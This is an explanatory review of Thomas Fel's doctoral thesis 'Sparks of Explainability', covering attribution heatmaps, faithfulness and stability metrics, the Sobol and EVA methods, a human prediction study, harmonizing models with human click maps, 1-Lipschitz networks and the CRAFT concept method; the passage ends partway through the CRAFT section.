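# Thomas Fel's doctoral thesis "Sparks of Explainability": explaining large vision models

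## What is the thesis about, and what does it add to heatmap explanations?

*Sparks of Explainability* is Thomas Fel's doctoral thesis in explainability, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Fel defended it in Toulouse on 25 July 2024 and posted it on arXiv in February 2025. Thomas Serre of Brown University and the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI) supervised the thesis. George Alvarez of Harvard and Céline Hudelot of Centrale Paris reviewed the manuscript. Ruth Fong of Princeton, Robert Geirhos of Google and Rufin VanRullen of the CNRS, the French national research centre, served as examiners.

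The thesis joins nine conference papers on image-recognition networks into one argument. In chapter 2, Fel builds better heatmaps, pictures that mark which parts of an image mattered to a model's decision, but finds that heatmaps often fail to help people predict what a model will do. He ends the chapter with two hypotheses about why. The models may work too differently from people and need changing, which Fel tries in chapter 3. Or heatmaps may leave out too much, because they show where the evidence is in an image but not what the model detects there. Chapter 4 presents methods for showing what the model detects.

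### Heatmaps and faithfulness

An attribution method takes a trained model and an image and scores each pixel by how much it mattered to the model's prediction. The scores, laid over the image in colour, make a heatmap. Some methods use gradients. Saliency computes how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would move the model's score for a class, SmoothGrad averages that over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activations of a late layer. Other methods treat the model as a black box and hide parts of the image. Occlusion covers one patch at a time, while RISE hides about half the image at random, thousands of times, and averages the results.

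Chapter 4 uses two more terms. A concept is a direction in a model's internal activations that stands for a recurring visual feature, such as stripes. A feature visualization is an image optimised to strongly activate a chosen neuron, channel or concept.

People judge a heatmap by where they would have looked themselves, so one that highlights the cat in a photograph of a cat looks right to them. But if the model relies on the grass around the cat, a good explanation centres on the grass. Faithfulness, which Fel also calls fidelity, is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that a heatmap can look plausible without being faithful. They randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer until nothing it had learned remained. A faithful heatmap should degrade as this happens, but some methods still produced coherent heatmaps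 that traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector would. Fel repeated the test and got the same result.

Researchers therefore test heatmaps by altering the image. The Deletion test replaces pixels with a filler value, called the baseline, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and tracks the model's score as it does so. The Deletion score is the area under the resulting curve. Lower is better, because the model's score drops early if the heatmap ranks the decisive pixels highest. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels back first, so higher is better. μFidelity replaces random sets of pixels with the baseline and correlates the importance the heatmap assigns to each set with the resulting drop in the model's score.

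### Stability under retraining: MeGe and ReCo

Those tests concern a heatmap and one fixed model. In *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020), Fel, David Vigouroux, Rémi Cadène and Thomas Serre asked whether an explanation would stay much the same if the training data changed slightly. The idea comes from learning theory, where an algorithm is stable if removing one training example barely changes its predictions. If a network classifies pandas by the dark patches around their eyes, its heatmap for a photograph of a panda should mark those patches whether or not that photograph was in the training set.

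The procedure splits the data into five equal folds and trains five networks to roughly equal accuracy, each on four of the folds. An image in fold 1 is used to train every network except network 1. All five networks produce a heatmap for that image, and the procedure measures the distance between network 1's map and each of the other four as one minus the absolute rank correlation between their pixel scores. The maps are compared on the same image because a panda's eyes, for example, appear in different places in different photographs, so two maps could disagree in every pixel and still highlight the same feature.

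Each distance $\delta$ then goes into a bin. If both networks classified the image correctly, it joins the set $S^{=}$, where small distances are desirable. If only one was right, it joins $S^{\neq}$, where large distances are desirable, since one explanation should not account for two contrary answers. Pairs in which both networks were wrong drop out. Mean generalizability, or MeGe, is

$$\text{MeGe} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{|S^{=}|}\sum_{\delta \in S^{=}} \delta\right)^{-1}.$$

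Identical maps give 1, and an average distance of 0.25 gives 0.8. Relative consistency, or ReCo, measures how cleanly a single cut-off $\lambda$ separates the two bins. With $S$ for both bins together,

$$\text{ReCo} = \max_{\lambda}\ \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{=}: \delta \le \lambda\}|}{|\{\delta \in S: \delta \le \lambda\}|} + \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{\neq}: \delta > \lambda\}|}{|\{\delta \in S: \delta > \lambda\}|} - 1.$$

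Suppose that at the best cut-off 90% of the smaller distances come from pairs that were both right, and 70% of the larger ones from pairs that split. ReCo is then 0.6. (Fel labels the two fractions true positive and true negative rates; as written they are what statisticians call predictive values.)

To check the measures, Fel deliberately damaged 175 predictors, either by adding noise to 5, 10 or 30% of their layers or by training them with the same percentages of wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo scores fell as the damage grew, while μFidelity scores hardly changed. A heatmap can be perfectly faithful to a network that has learned the wrong things, so this isn't a defect in μFidelity, but it means a good faithfulness score isn't evidence of a sensible model.

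MeGe has a flaw too. An edge detector, which ignores the network, would draw the same map five times and score a perfect 1. Fel notes a milder case in Integrated Gradients and a related method, which multiply their scores by the image and so artificially raise their MeGe. He sensibly recommends checking faithfulness first, then using MeGe and ReCo to choose among the methods that pass. For ResNet-50, a standard network, on 50 classes of ImageNet photographs, this approach favours RISE, with a ReCo of 0.59, over Grad-CAM, with 0.35.

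The same scores can also be used to rank models instead of methods. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, Fel trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than their input does. They scored better than ordinary networks of comparable accuracy on both MeGe and ReCo under every attribution method tested except Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM.

### The Sobol method

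Fel, Cadène and colleagues introduced their black-box method in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021). The method divides the image into an 11-by-11 grid and gives each of the 121 cells a random number between 0 and 1. The number sets how far the cell fades towards a flat baseline value, from unchanged at 1 to completely replaced at 0. The model is run on the resulting image, and the process is repeated with new random numbers. The method then calculates how much of the variation in the class score each cell accounts for.

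The accounting comes from global sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics common in the study of physical systems. When the mask values $m_1, \dots, m_d$ are independent, the model's score splits uniquely into a constant, a part for each cell alone, a part for each pair, and so on up. The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(f_i) + \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Var}(f_{ij}) + \dots$$

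A part's Sobol index is its variance divided by the total variance. A cell's first-order index $S_i$ is the share due to the cell alone. Its total index $S_{T_i}$ adds every interaction involving the cell, and the heatmap shows this total index.

An example with two cells shows the difference. Suppose the score is $f = m_1 m_2$, so that the model needs both cells, and both masks are uniform on [0,1]. The mean of $f$ is 1/4 and the mean of its square is 1/9, so its variance is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. Cell 1 alone contributes $m_1/2 - 1/4$, which has variance 1/48, or 3/144. Its first-order index is therefore 3/7, and by symmetry cell 2 has the same index. The remaining term is the interaction $(m_1 - 1/2)(m_2 - 1/2)$, which has variance 1/144 and index 1/7. Each cell's total index is 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7. The two totals add up to more than 1 because each includes the full interaction.

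If either cell is enough on its own, then $f = m_1 + m_2 - m_1 m_2$. Occlusion, which hides one cell at a time from the complete image, finds no drop and gives both cells zero importance. The Sobol indices are the same as before, 3/7, 1/7 and 4/7. So the method detects redundant evidence that Occlusion misses, but the indices alone do not show whether the model needs both cells or just one, or whether a cell counts for or against the class. Fel offers a signed variant that takes its sign from Occlusion, but it has a worse Deletion score on ImageNet.

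With 121 cells the full decomposition has $2^{121}$ terms, so the method estimates the total indices directly. Draw $N$ masks as the rows of a matrix $A$ and another $N$ as the rows of $B$. For each cell $i$, build $C^{(i)}$ by copying $A$ and swapping in column $i$ from $B$. Row $j$ of $A$ and row $j$ of $C^{(i)}$ are then the same mask except in cell $i$, and

$$\hat S_{T_i} = \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(f(A_j) - f(C^{(i)}_j)\right)^2}{\hat V},$$

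where $\hat V$ is the estimated variance of the score. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity equals its variance, so the numerator estimates how much the score still varies when every other cell holds still. The masks come from a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, which covers the space of possible masks more evenly than ordinary random numbers and lets the estimate settle sooner.

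The method requires $N(d+2)$ runs of the model. With $N = 32$ and $d = 121$, that is 3,936 runs, compared with about 8,000 for RISE. In Fel's timings, it takes 6.4 seconds per image and RISE takes 13.2. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals, takes 0.015 seconds. The Deletion scores below come from 2,000 ImageNet images and four networks; lower is better.

| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
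|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Saliency | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.122 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Sobol (total index) | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |

Sobol beats RISE on every network with half the computation. Counting interactions clearly helps, since the ResNet50V2 score worsens from 0.121 to 0.170 with first-order indices alone. Fel's claim that the method surpasses the best methods with access to the model's internals holds on this test only for ResNet50V2, and by 0.002. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both score better than Sobol on the other three networks.

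### How much the baseline decides

Margins that thin depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Fel ran the Deletion test with grey, and critics had already pointed out that a fixed baseline favours methods that use the same one internally. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025), which Fel co-authored and whose title page is dated June 2024, a month before his defence, measured the effect of this choice. It scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with different baselines, including black, the image's mean, noise and shuffled pixels. The Deletion ranking changed enough that a researcher could favour a method by choosing a baseline that suits it.

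Even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, the best explanation method depends on how the test changes the pixels. Setting a pixel to zero removes $w_i x_i$ from the output, so the best ranking follows the product of weight and pixel. Picard and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion are then among the optimal methods. If the test adds uniform noise to the pixel instead, the effect depends on $w_i$ alone, and the optimal methods become Saliency and SmoothGrad.

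Insertion gave steadier rankings, but for a bad reason. About 80% of its score builds up on images far from the network's training data, so it mostly rewards methods that quickly bring the image closer to that data. Most of Deletion's score comes from fairly normal images. But the fillers, or baselines, that remove information well also push images furthest from normal, and the authors found no standard baseline that avoids this trade-off. They propose optimising an image that drives the network's next-to-last layer to zero, which gives each model its own baseline for missing information. This reduces the trade-off but does not eliminate it.

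This weakens the Sobol method's comparison with RISE less than it might seem to, since both methods hide parts of the image behind a flat value and share any advantage that brings. But the Sobol method and Integrated Gradients differ by only 0.002 on ResNet50V2, which is too small a difference to rank them when only one baseline was tested.

### EVA and its guarantee

Fel also tried the Sobol method and six others on FRSign, a collection of more than 100,000 images of French railway signals. For red, yellow and violet signals, the heatmaps of a ResNet-50 fell on the lamps. For correctly classified white signals, they fell elsewhere, in no consistent place. Fel concluded that heatmaps may not reveal what the feature is, a problem chapter 4 addresses, and that people who rely on heatmaps need firmer guarantees.

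Sampling cannot give a guarantee because it misses nearly all the possible cases. An image cut into 64 segments, for example, has more than $10^{19}$ combinations of hidden and visible segments. Fel, Mélanie Ducoffe and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022). Their method, EVA (Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis), uses tools that engineers use to prove that a network is robust. These tools pass a whole range of images through the network at once. If inputs $a$ and $b$ can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a unit that computes $2a - b$ must lie between −1 and 2. Carrying such intervals through every layer gives a lower bound $f_{\min}$ and an upper bound $f_{\max}$ for each class score, valid for every image in the range. The bounds are certain but usually loose, because different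 units may never reach their extremes together.

EVA uses the bounds to measure how easily a rival class could overtake the predicted class $c$. Let $\mathfrak{B}$ be the set of allowed perturbations of the image $x$. The adversarial overlap is the largest lead that any other class $c'$ could gain within it, and the verified bounds put a ceiling on it:

$$\overline{AO}(x, \mathfrak{B}) = \max_{c' \neq c}\ f^{(c')}_{\max}(x, \mathfrak{B}) - f^{(c)}_{\min}(x, \mathfrak{B}).$$

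If this is zero or less, no perturbation in $\mathfrak{B}$ can put a rival ahead. To score a group of pixels $u$, EVA computes the overlap twice, once with every pixel free to change and once with $u$ frozen, and takes the difference:

$$\text{EVA}(x, u, \mathfrak{B}) = \overline{AO}(x, \mathfrak{B}) - \overline{AO}(x, \mathfrak{B}_u).$$

For example, if every part of the image can vary, a rival class's score might rise to 3 while the score for "dog" might fall to 1, an overlap of 2. If the dog's head is held fixed, the rival can reach only 1.5 while "dog" stays above 2, an overlap of −0.5. The head's importance score is the drop in overlap, 2.5.

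On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, EVA clearly led on all three faithfulness tests, Deletion, Insertion and μFidelity. Its Deletion score was 0.089 (lower is better), and the next best was SmoothGrad's 0.185. EVA came second on Robustness-Sr, which measures the smallest change to the top-ranked pixels that flips the decision, and so needs no filler. Greedy-AS came first, but it searches with the same attack that the test uses, and it took 335 seconds for a batch that EVA finished in 1.3 seconds. On CIFAR-10, EVA had the best Deletion score (0.164) and by far the best μFidelity (0.352, with RISE next at 0.157), but it trailed Grad-CAM++ on Insertion and Greedy-AS on Robustness-Sr.

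How much of this comes from the verification is less clear. In an appendix, Fel compares EVA with a version that only samples perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the sampling version does better on two of the four scores, μFidelity and Robustness-Sr, though it takes about fifteen times as long. Tight bounds do help. On MNIST, replacing the crudest bounds with the tightest available cut the Deletion score from 0.148 to 0.089. This is to be expected, because EVA scores a pixel by subtracting one upper bound from another. The difference is not itself a bound, so looseness in either one can distort the score. Fel proves that EVA ranks the decisive pixels first, but the proof uses the exact overlap, which EVA does not compute, and assumes that the smallest perturbation that flips the decision is unique. EVA's bounds are guaranteed to cover every perturbation, but this does not guarantee that the resulting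 heatmap is right.

On ImageNet, EVA no longer covers every perturbation. Fel introduces it as "the first explainability method that scales to large vision models with formal guarantees", but the tighter verification tools could not handle a network that large. The ImageNet version therefore samples perturbations, records the lowest and highest value of each activation in the next-to-last layer, and applies verified bounds only from there to the output, which is little more than the final layer. Sampling can miss the true extremes, and Fel concedes that this version "sacrifices theoretical guarantees". In the thesis's experiments, EVA has formal guarantees only on small networks. Its ImageNet results are also more ordinary. It leads on Insertion at 0.289, just ahead of Grad-CAM++ at 0.285, but four gradient methods beat it on Deletion. It took 6,454 seconds to produce 100 explanations, compared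 with 1,215 for RISE.

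## Why did heatmaps fail to help people, and are the models to blame?

Deletion, MeGe and the other measures described so far produce a score without anyone looking at a heatmap. In the study that closes chapter 2 of the thesis, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people. They reasoned that someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output on a new image, including its mistakes. They call a person who tries to do this a meta-predictor.

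### The prediction test

A participant first studies $K$ images, each shown with the model's answer and a heatmap. The participant then guesses the model's answer on new images, this time without heatmaps. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ the guess of someone who trained with heatmaps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ the guess of someone who saw the same images and answers without them. Then

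$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\left(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\right)}{P\left(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\right)}.$$

If people who trained with heatmaps correctly predict 75% of the model's answers and those who trained without them predict 60%, the score is 1.25. A score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference. The test images come without heatmaps because otherwise a method could get a perfect score by encoding the model's answer in the heatmap, without teaching people anything.

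Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After they removed people who failed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions or an attention check, 723 remained across three scenarios, about 30 for each of eight conditions per scenario. Six conditions used different attribution methods and one used no explanation. The eighth was a control that showed a heatmap of visually striking areas, computed from the image alone, because any extra picture might make people pay closer attention. In each of three sessions, participants studied five training images and then made predictions for seven new ones. The training images stayed available during the test so that people did not have to rely on memory. The overall Utility score combines the three sessions.

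In the first scenario, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass. In the second, a network classified leaves from two plant families. The leaves had similar outlines, so the useful clues were in the veins and edges. The third used a standard ResNet-50 and two ImageNet classes it often confuses, kit fox and red fox. For the huskies and the foxes, the researchers chose images so that the model was wrong half the time. A participant who ignored the model and named the real animal would therefore score 50%.

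The table gives each method's Utility score, with an asterisk where people did significantly better than with no explanation. "Similarity" measures how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes look. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

| Method | Husky/wolf Utility | Similarity | Leaves Utility | Similarity | Foxes Utility | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
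| Saliency | 1.06 | 0.304 | 1.13* | 0.334 | 1.00 | 0.378 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 0.292 | 1.11* | 0.411 | 0.98 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 0.285 | 1.13* | 0.286 | 0.93 | 0.384 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 0.241 | 1.10 | 0.312 | 0.90 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 0.282 | 1.10 | 0.277 | 0.92 | 0.410 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 0.309 | 1.05 | 0.440 | 0.95 | 0.378 |
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | – | 1.02 | – | 0.94 | – |

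Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves. People who trained with it predicted about 82% of the model's answers, compared with 62% for people who trained without heatmaps. On the leaves, Saliency and SmoothGrad helped most, though the gains were smaller. Colin and colleagues suggest that the best method depends on the size of the feature. Grad-CAM highlights coarse regions, which works for a snowy background but blurs the veins of a leaf. Saliency's fine speckle picks out the veins but makes a background look like noise. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly on both of these tasks. On the foxes, no method raised accuracy above the 60% that people reached without explanations.

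In the thesis's abstract, Fel writes that attribution methods "prove to be of little use in understanding the models". The results are better than that suggests, since heatmaps helped in two of the three scenarios. But they did not help at all in the fox scenario, which is the closest to debugging an ordinary, high-performing model.

### Three explanations for the failure

Colin and colleagues first asked whether the fox heatmaps were less faithful. They plotted Utility against Deletion scores for every method and dataset and found no pattern that distinguished the foxes. Across methods, the relation between faithfulness and Utility was weak and possibly negative. Some of the least useful methods for the huskies and the leaves were among the most faithful. Insertion and μFidelity predicted usefulness no better. Deletion rankings depend heavily on the baseline, so the metric may explain some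 of this. Still, a good Deletion score isn't evidence that a heatmap will help anyone.

Next they tested whether heatmaps could be faithful but too complex to learn from. They measured complexity by how much each heatmap shrank under JPEG compression, since simpler images compress more. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for the huskies, but there was no clear relation for the leaves, and the fox heatmaps were no more complex than the rest.

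They favour the explanation that heatmaps do not show what the model detects. A heatmap can mark a fox's ear, for example, without showing whether the model responds to the ear's shape, size or colour. This should matter little when the regions marked for the two classes look obviously different, as snow and grass do, but a great deal when both contain a similar ear. To test this, Colin and colleagues cut out the regions that each method ranked highest and compared them across the classes with LPIPS, a learned measure that approximates human judgements of visual similarity. Utility fell as similarity rose, and they suggest that heatmaps may stop helping altogether above some threshold of similarity.

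The evidence for a threshold is weak. Integrated Gradients has a similarity of 0.411 on the leaves, higher than any method has on the foxes, yet it significantly helped people on the leaves. The relation between similarity and Utility also differs between datasets. On the huskies, every increase in similarity comes with an equal or lower Utility score. But heatmap complexity also tracks Utility on that dataset, so we can't use it to tell the two explanations apart. On the foxes, where all the similarity scores lie between 0.378 and 0.410, there is no clear relation.

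Most of the case therefore rests on a comparison of three datasets, which also differ in the network, the task and how well people did without help. The failure was found on a single pair of fox classes, which Colin and colleagues picked because the model often confuses them. Perhaps the model's errors on foxes follow no rule that anyone could learn from fifteen images, even with a different kind of explanation. Hua Shen and Ting-Hao Huang (2020) had also found that heatmaps did not help people with ImageNet errors, so the failure probably isn't limited to foxes. The reason for it remains a conjecture, and Fel's concept explanations, which do try to show what the model detects, did not help on the foxes either.

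### Two hypotheses

This result led Fel to the two hypotheses behind the rest of the thesis, which could both be true. One is that the problem lies in the model, whose strategy may be so unlike a person's that no heatmap could make it clear. The other is that it lies in the heatmaps, which leave people to guess, perhaps wrongly, what the model detects.

The human study gives more support to the second hypothesis. Heatmaps helped most with the husky model, which classified animals by the ground they stood on. This suggests that a strategy that people don't use can still be easy for them to learn if it is simple. For the first hypothesis, Fel argues that many models reach the same accuracy in different ways, and some may be easier to predict than others. He pursues this idea in chapter 3 as "alignment", meaning how closely the image regions a model relies on match the regions people rely on.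 This is much narrower than the usual meaning in AI safety, which is getting a system to act on its developers' or users' intentions.

### Comparing models with people

The human data for the comparison come from two online games by Drew Linsley and colleagues. In ClickMe, a player marks the parts of a picture that seem most important for recognising the object. The game reveals only those parts to the player's partner, a neural network called VGG16, which tries to name the object. Averaging over players gives a click map of how likely people were to select each pixel. ClickMe covers 196,499 ImageNet images. A smaller game, Clicktionary, pairs two people and covers 200. Because players choose the parts themselves, the maps show what people believe matters, and in ClickMe, what they believe will help a network. Players mostly chose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the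 blade of a shovel.

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared the ClickMe maps with Saliency heatmaps from 84 networks. They computed the rank correlation between the two maps for each image, then divided the average by 0.66, the correlation between click maps from two random halves of the players. A score of 100% would mean that a model's heatmaps match people's click maps as closely as the click maps from the two halves match each other.

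No standard model came close. The best, DenseNet121, scored 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Half of the networks did no better than the average click map, a blob in the middle of the picture that is the same for every image. Among the models of the time that were more accurate than DenseNet121, higher accuracy came with lower alignment with people. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, but so did BagNet33, which is only 63% accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine alignment.

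The choice of Saliency makes these scores hard to interpret. Fel and colleagues used it because it works on every network without tuning, but ordinary networks have noisy gradients. A low score could mean that a model relies on the wrong regions, or that it relies on the right ones but Saliency shows them poorly. In the husky experiment, Saliency did not significantly help people notice that a model was using the background.

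A second experiment avoids this problem. In it, 199 people saw pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. The networks did the same task. Fel and colleagues then compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the picture appeared, which requires no heatmap from the network. More accurate models again tended to match people less, and BagNet33 matched them best, so the trend is harder to dismiss as an artefact of noisy gradients. The researchers suggest this may be because newer networks have become better than people at the task, or because they exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, such as backgrounds that tend to appear with certain objects.

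### Harmonization

Fel and colleagues then trained networks to match the click maps, a procedure they call harmonization. In the thesis's notation, $\Phi(f,x)$ is the model's heatmap for image $x$, here its gradient, and $\gamma^\star_x$ is the click map. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(f,x,y) + \beta\|\theta\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\big(z(P_i(\Phi(f,x)))\big)^+ - \big(z(P_i(\gamma^\star_x))\big)^+\right\|_2^2.$$

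The first term, cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for giving the correct label $y$ too low a probability. The second discourages large weights $\theta$. The third penalises differences between the heatmap and the click map, and $\lambda$ sets how much this penalty counts relative to accuracy.

In the third term, $P_i$ allows for human clicks not being accurate to the pixel. It produces $n$ versions of each map, the first at full size and the others progressively blurred and shrunk, and the loss compares the two maps at every scale. Gradients and click probabilities have different units, so $z$ rescales each map to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The superscript $+$ then sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions of above-average importance. For example, a four-pixel click map with values 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 and a heatmap with values 2, 2, 2 and 10 both become 0,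 0, 0 and 1.73 after these two steps, so the penalty at that scale is zero.

Fel also proves that if two models have identical heatmaps for every possible image, their outputs differ only by a constant. For signed gradients, this is the familiar fact that functions with the same derivative differ by a constant. He takes the theorem to suggest that learning someone's explanations means implicitly learning their decisions. But harmonization falls far short of the theorem's condition, because it only brings blurred, rescaled maps closer together on a subset of images.

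The team harmonized four networks: VGG16, ResNet-50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The ViT gained most. Its alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 became much more aligned but hardly more accurate. The gain in accuracy is surprising because an extra training goal could interfere with the main one. To check whether the gain came from their training recipe, the team trained ResNet-50 and VGG16 with the same recipe but without click maps, and these networks matched published accuracy. The team reports no such check for the ViT, so the recipe may account for part of its 4% gain.

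The rise in alignment is less surprising, because the training loss and the alignment score both compare gradients with ClickMe maps. A network could in principle learn to produce human-looking gradients without changing much else. The best evidence against this comes from the timed animal task, which was not used in training. On that task, harmonized models, and the ViT in particular, matched people's accuracy curves more closely than expected from their accuracy. This suggests harmonization changed how the models recognise objects as well as how their heatmaps look.

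### Why 1-Lipschitz networks give cleaner heatmaps

Click maps take a lot of effort to collect, so Fel also tried 1-Lipschitz networks, which don't need them. Explanations of these networks had already proved more stable under retraining. A network $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if $|f(x) - f(z)| \le \|x - z\|$ for any two images $x$ and $z$. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total work, to explain why these networks produce cleaner heatmaps.

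Suppose $\mu$ is the distribution of cat images and $\nu$ the distribution of dog images. A transport plan pairs cats with dogs, and the best plan makes the average distance within pairs as small as possible. A classical theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein gives this minimum distance in another form:

$$W_1(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[f(x)].$$

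In other words, it is the largest gap that a 1-Lipschitz function can create between the average cat score and the average dog score. If a cat and its paired dog are 4 units apart, their scores can differ by at most 4. The best function reaches this limit for every pair, so its score falls at the maximum rate all along the straight line from cat to dog. It cannot fall faster in any other direction, so the gradient at the cat lies along that line.

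A function that only maximises this gap can be a poor classifier. Serrurier and colleagues therefore train their networks to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(m - y f(x))_+\right],$$

where $y$ is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The last term penalises any image that does not score at least $m$ on the correct side of zero. They prove that for the optimal $f$, the image paired with a cat $x$ is $x - t\nabla f(x)$ for some $t \ge 0$. If the two classes are far enough apart, the point $x - f(x)\nabla f(x)$ also lies exactly on the decision boundary, so the size of the score is the distance to the boundary.

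A one-dimensional case shows both results. If all the cats are at 2 and all the dogs are at −2, the function $f(x) = x$ is optimal and has gradient 1. From a cat, a step of $f(2) = 2$ against the gradient reaches the boundary at 0, and a step of 4 reaches the dogs.

In an ordinary network, a tiny change that looks like noise can often flip the decision. The gradient points towards that change, so the heatmap looks like noise too. In an optimal 1-Lipschitz network, the gradient points towards an example of the other class, so the heatmap marks the pixels that would have to change to turn a cat into a dog. This is a counterfactual explanation because it shows what would have led to a different decision. Serrurier and colleagues demonstrate this on simple datasets, where following the gradient turns a handwritten 0 into a 5 and a closed mouth into an open one.

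On ImageNet, these counterfactuals are less clear. The authors suggest that it may be hard to define a transport plan for every pair of 1,000 classes. But their 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50 matched the click maps better than the other models they tested, including the harmonized ResNet-50, although it had never trained on click maps. Its saliency maps were also more faithful. μFidelity, measured by replacing pixels with uniform noise, rose from 0.004 to 0.240. However, accuracy fell from 75% to 67%, or to 70% with twice as many parameters, and training took three to six times as long. The accuracy gap makes 1-Lipschitz networks an awkward test of Fel's idea that, among equally accurate models, some are easier to understand.

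### Are aligned models easier to predict?

Fel never answers this in Chapter 3. He could have tested it by giving one group heatmaps from a harmonized ResNet-50 and another group heatmaps from an ordinary one, then comparing how well each group predicted its model. He repeats the Utility test only for concept explanations. The "large-scale human experiment" that Serrurier and colleagues mention is the comparison with click maps, in which nobody had to predict what their networks would do. So Fel tested the first hypothesis only by measuring how closely models resemble people, mostly by comparing their heatmaps with human ones.

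Resemblance may not be a good substitute. In the paper on the prediction test, Colin and colleagues warned against judging attribution methods by their agreement with human annotations, because earlier work had found that such agreement did not predict how much a method helped people make decisions. Their warning was about methods, whereas the click-map scores compare models, but agreement could fail to predict helpfulness for models too. A harmonized network might rely on a fox's face, as a person would, and still classify the fox by some detail of the fur there that no one would think to check.

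## How does the thesis find out what a model sees?

With a heatmap, people still have to guess what the model detects in the highlighted region. In chapter 4, Fel addresses this by splitting the model's internal activations into concepts, estimating how much each one affects the decision, and showing people what the concepts look like.

A ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", and a heatmap did not make clear why. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tentatively traced the mistake to two concepts. One looked like dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and the other like the ski pants that people wear to clear snow.

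Researchers could already test whether a model used a given concept with a method by Been Kim and colleagues (2018), but someone had to choose the concept and collect example images. ACE, a method by Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), found concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and clustering the segments' activations. However, it surrounded each segment with a filler value, which can distort the activations, and it assigned each segment to only one concept.

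### How CRAFT works

CRAFT starts with the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, since the aim is to explain the model's behaviour. It takes random crops of these images and enlarges them to full size. Developers often train image models on crops, so CRAFT can use them without adding filler. It then runs the crops through the network and records the activations at a late layer. In a convolutional network, it averages the activations over all positions in the crop, so that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as the same concept.

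The activations of $n$ crops form the rows of a matrix $A$. CRAFT approximates $A$ by non-negative matrix factorization (NMF):

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\ V \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|A - UV^{\top}\right\|_F^2.$$

Each column of $V$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. The formula minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. Suppose three crops have activations (2,0,2), (0,3,0) and (2,3,2). Two concepts, (2,0,2) and (0,3,0), reproduce them exactly. The first crop contains only the first concept, the second only the second, and the third one unit of each. Because no number can be negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. Fel used 25 concepts per class. To interpret a concept, people look at the crops that contain the most of it. For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to include the engine, the blade,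 a human head and a tree trunk.

The late layers of a classifier pull images of the same class together, which can merge several features into one confusing concept. When this happens, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorizes their activations at an earlier layer. This recursion splits the concept into sub-concepts.

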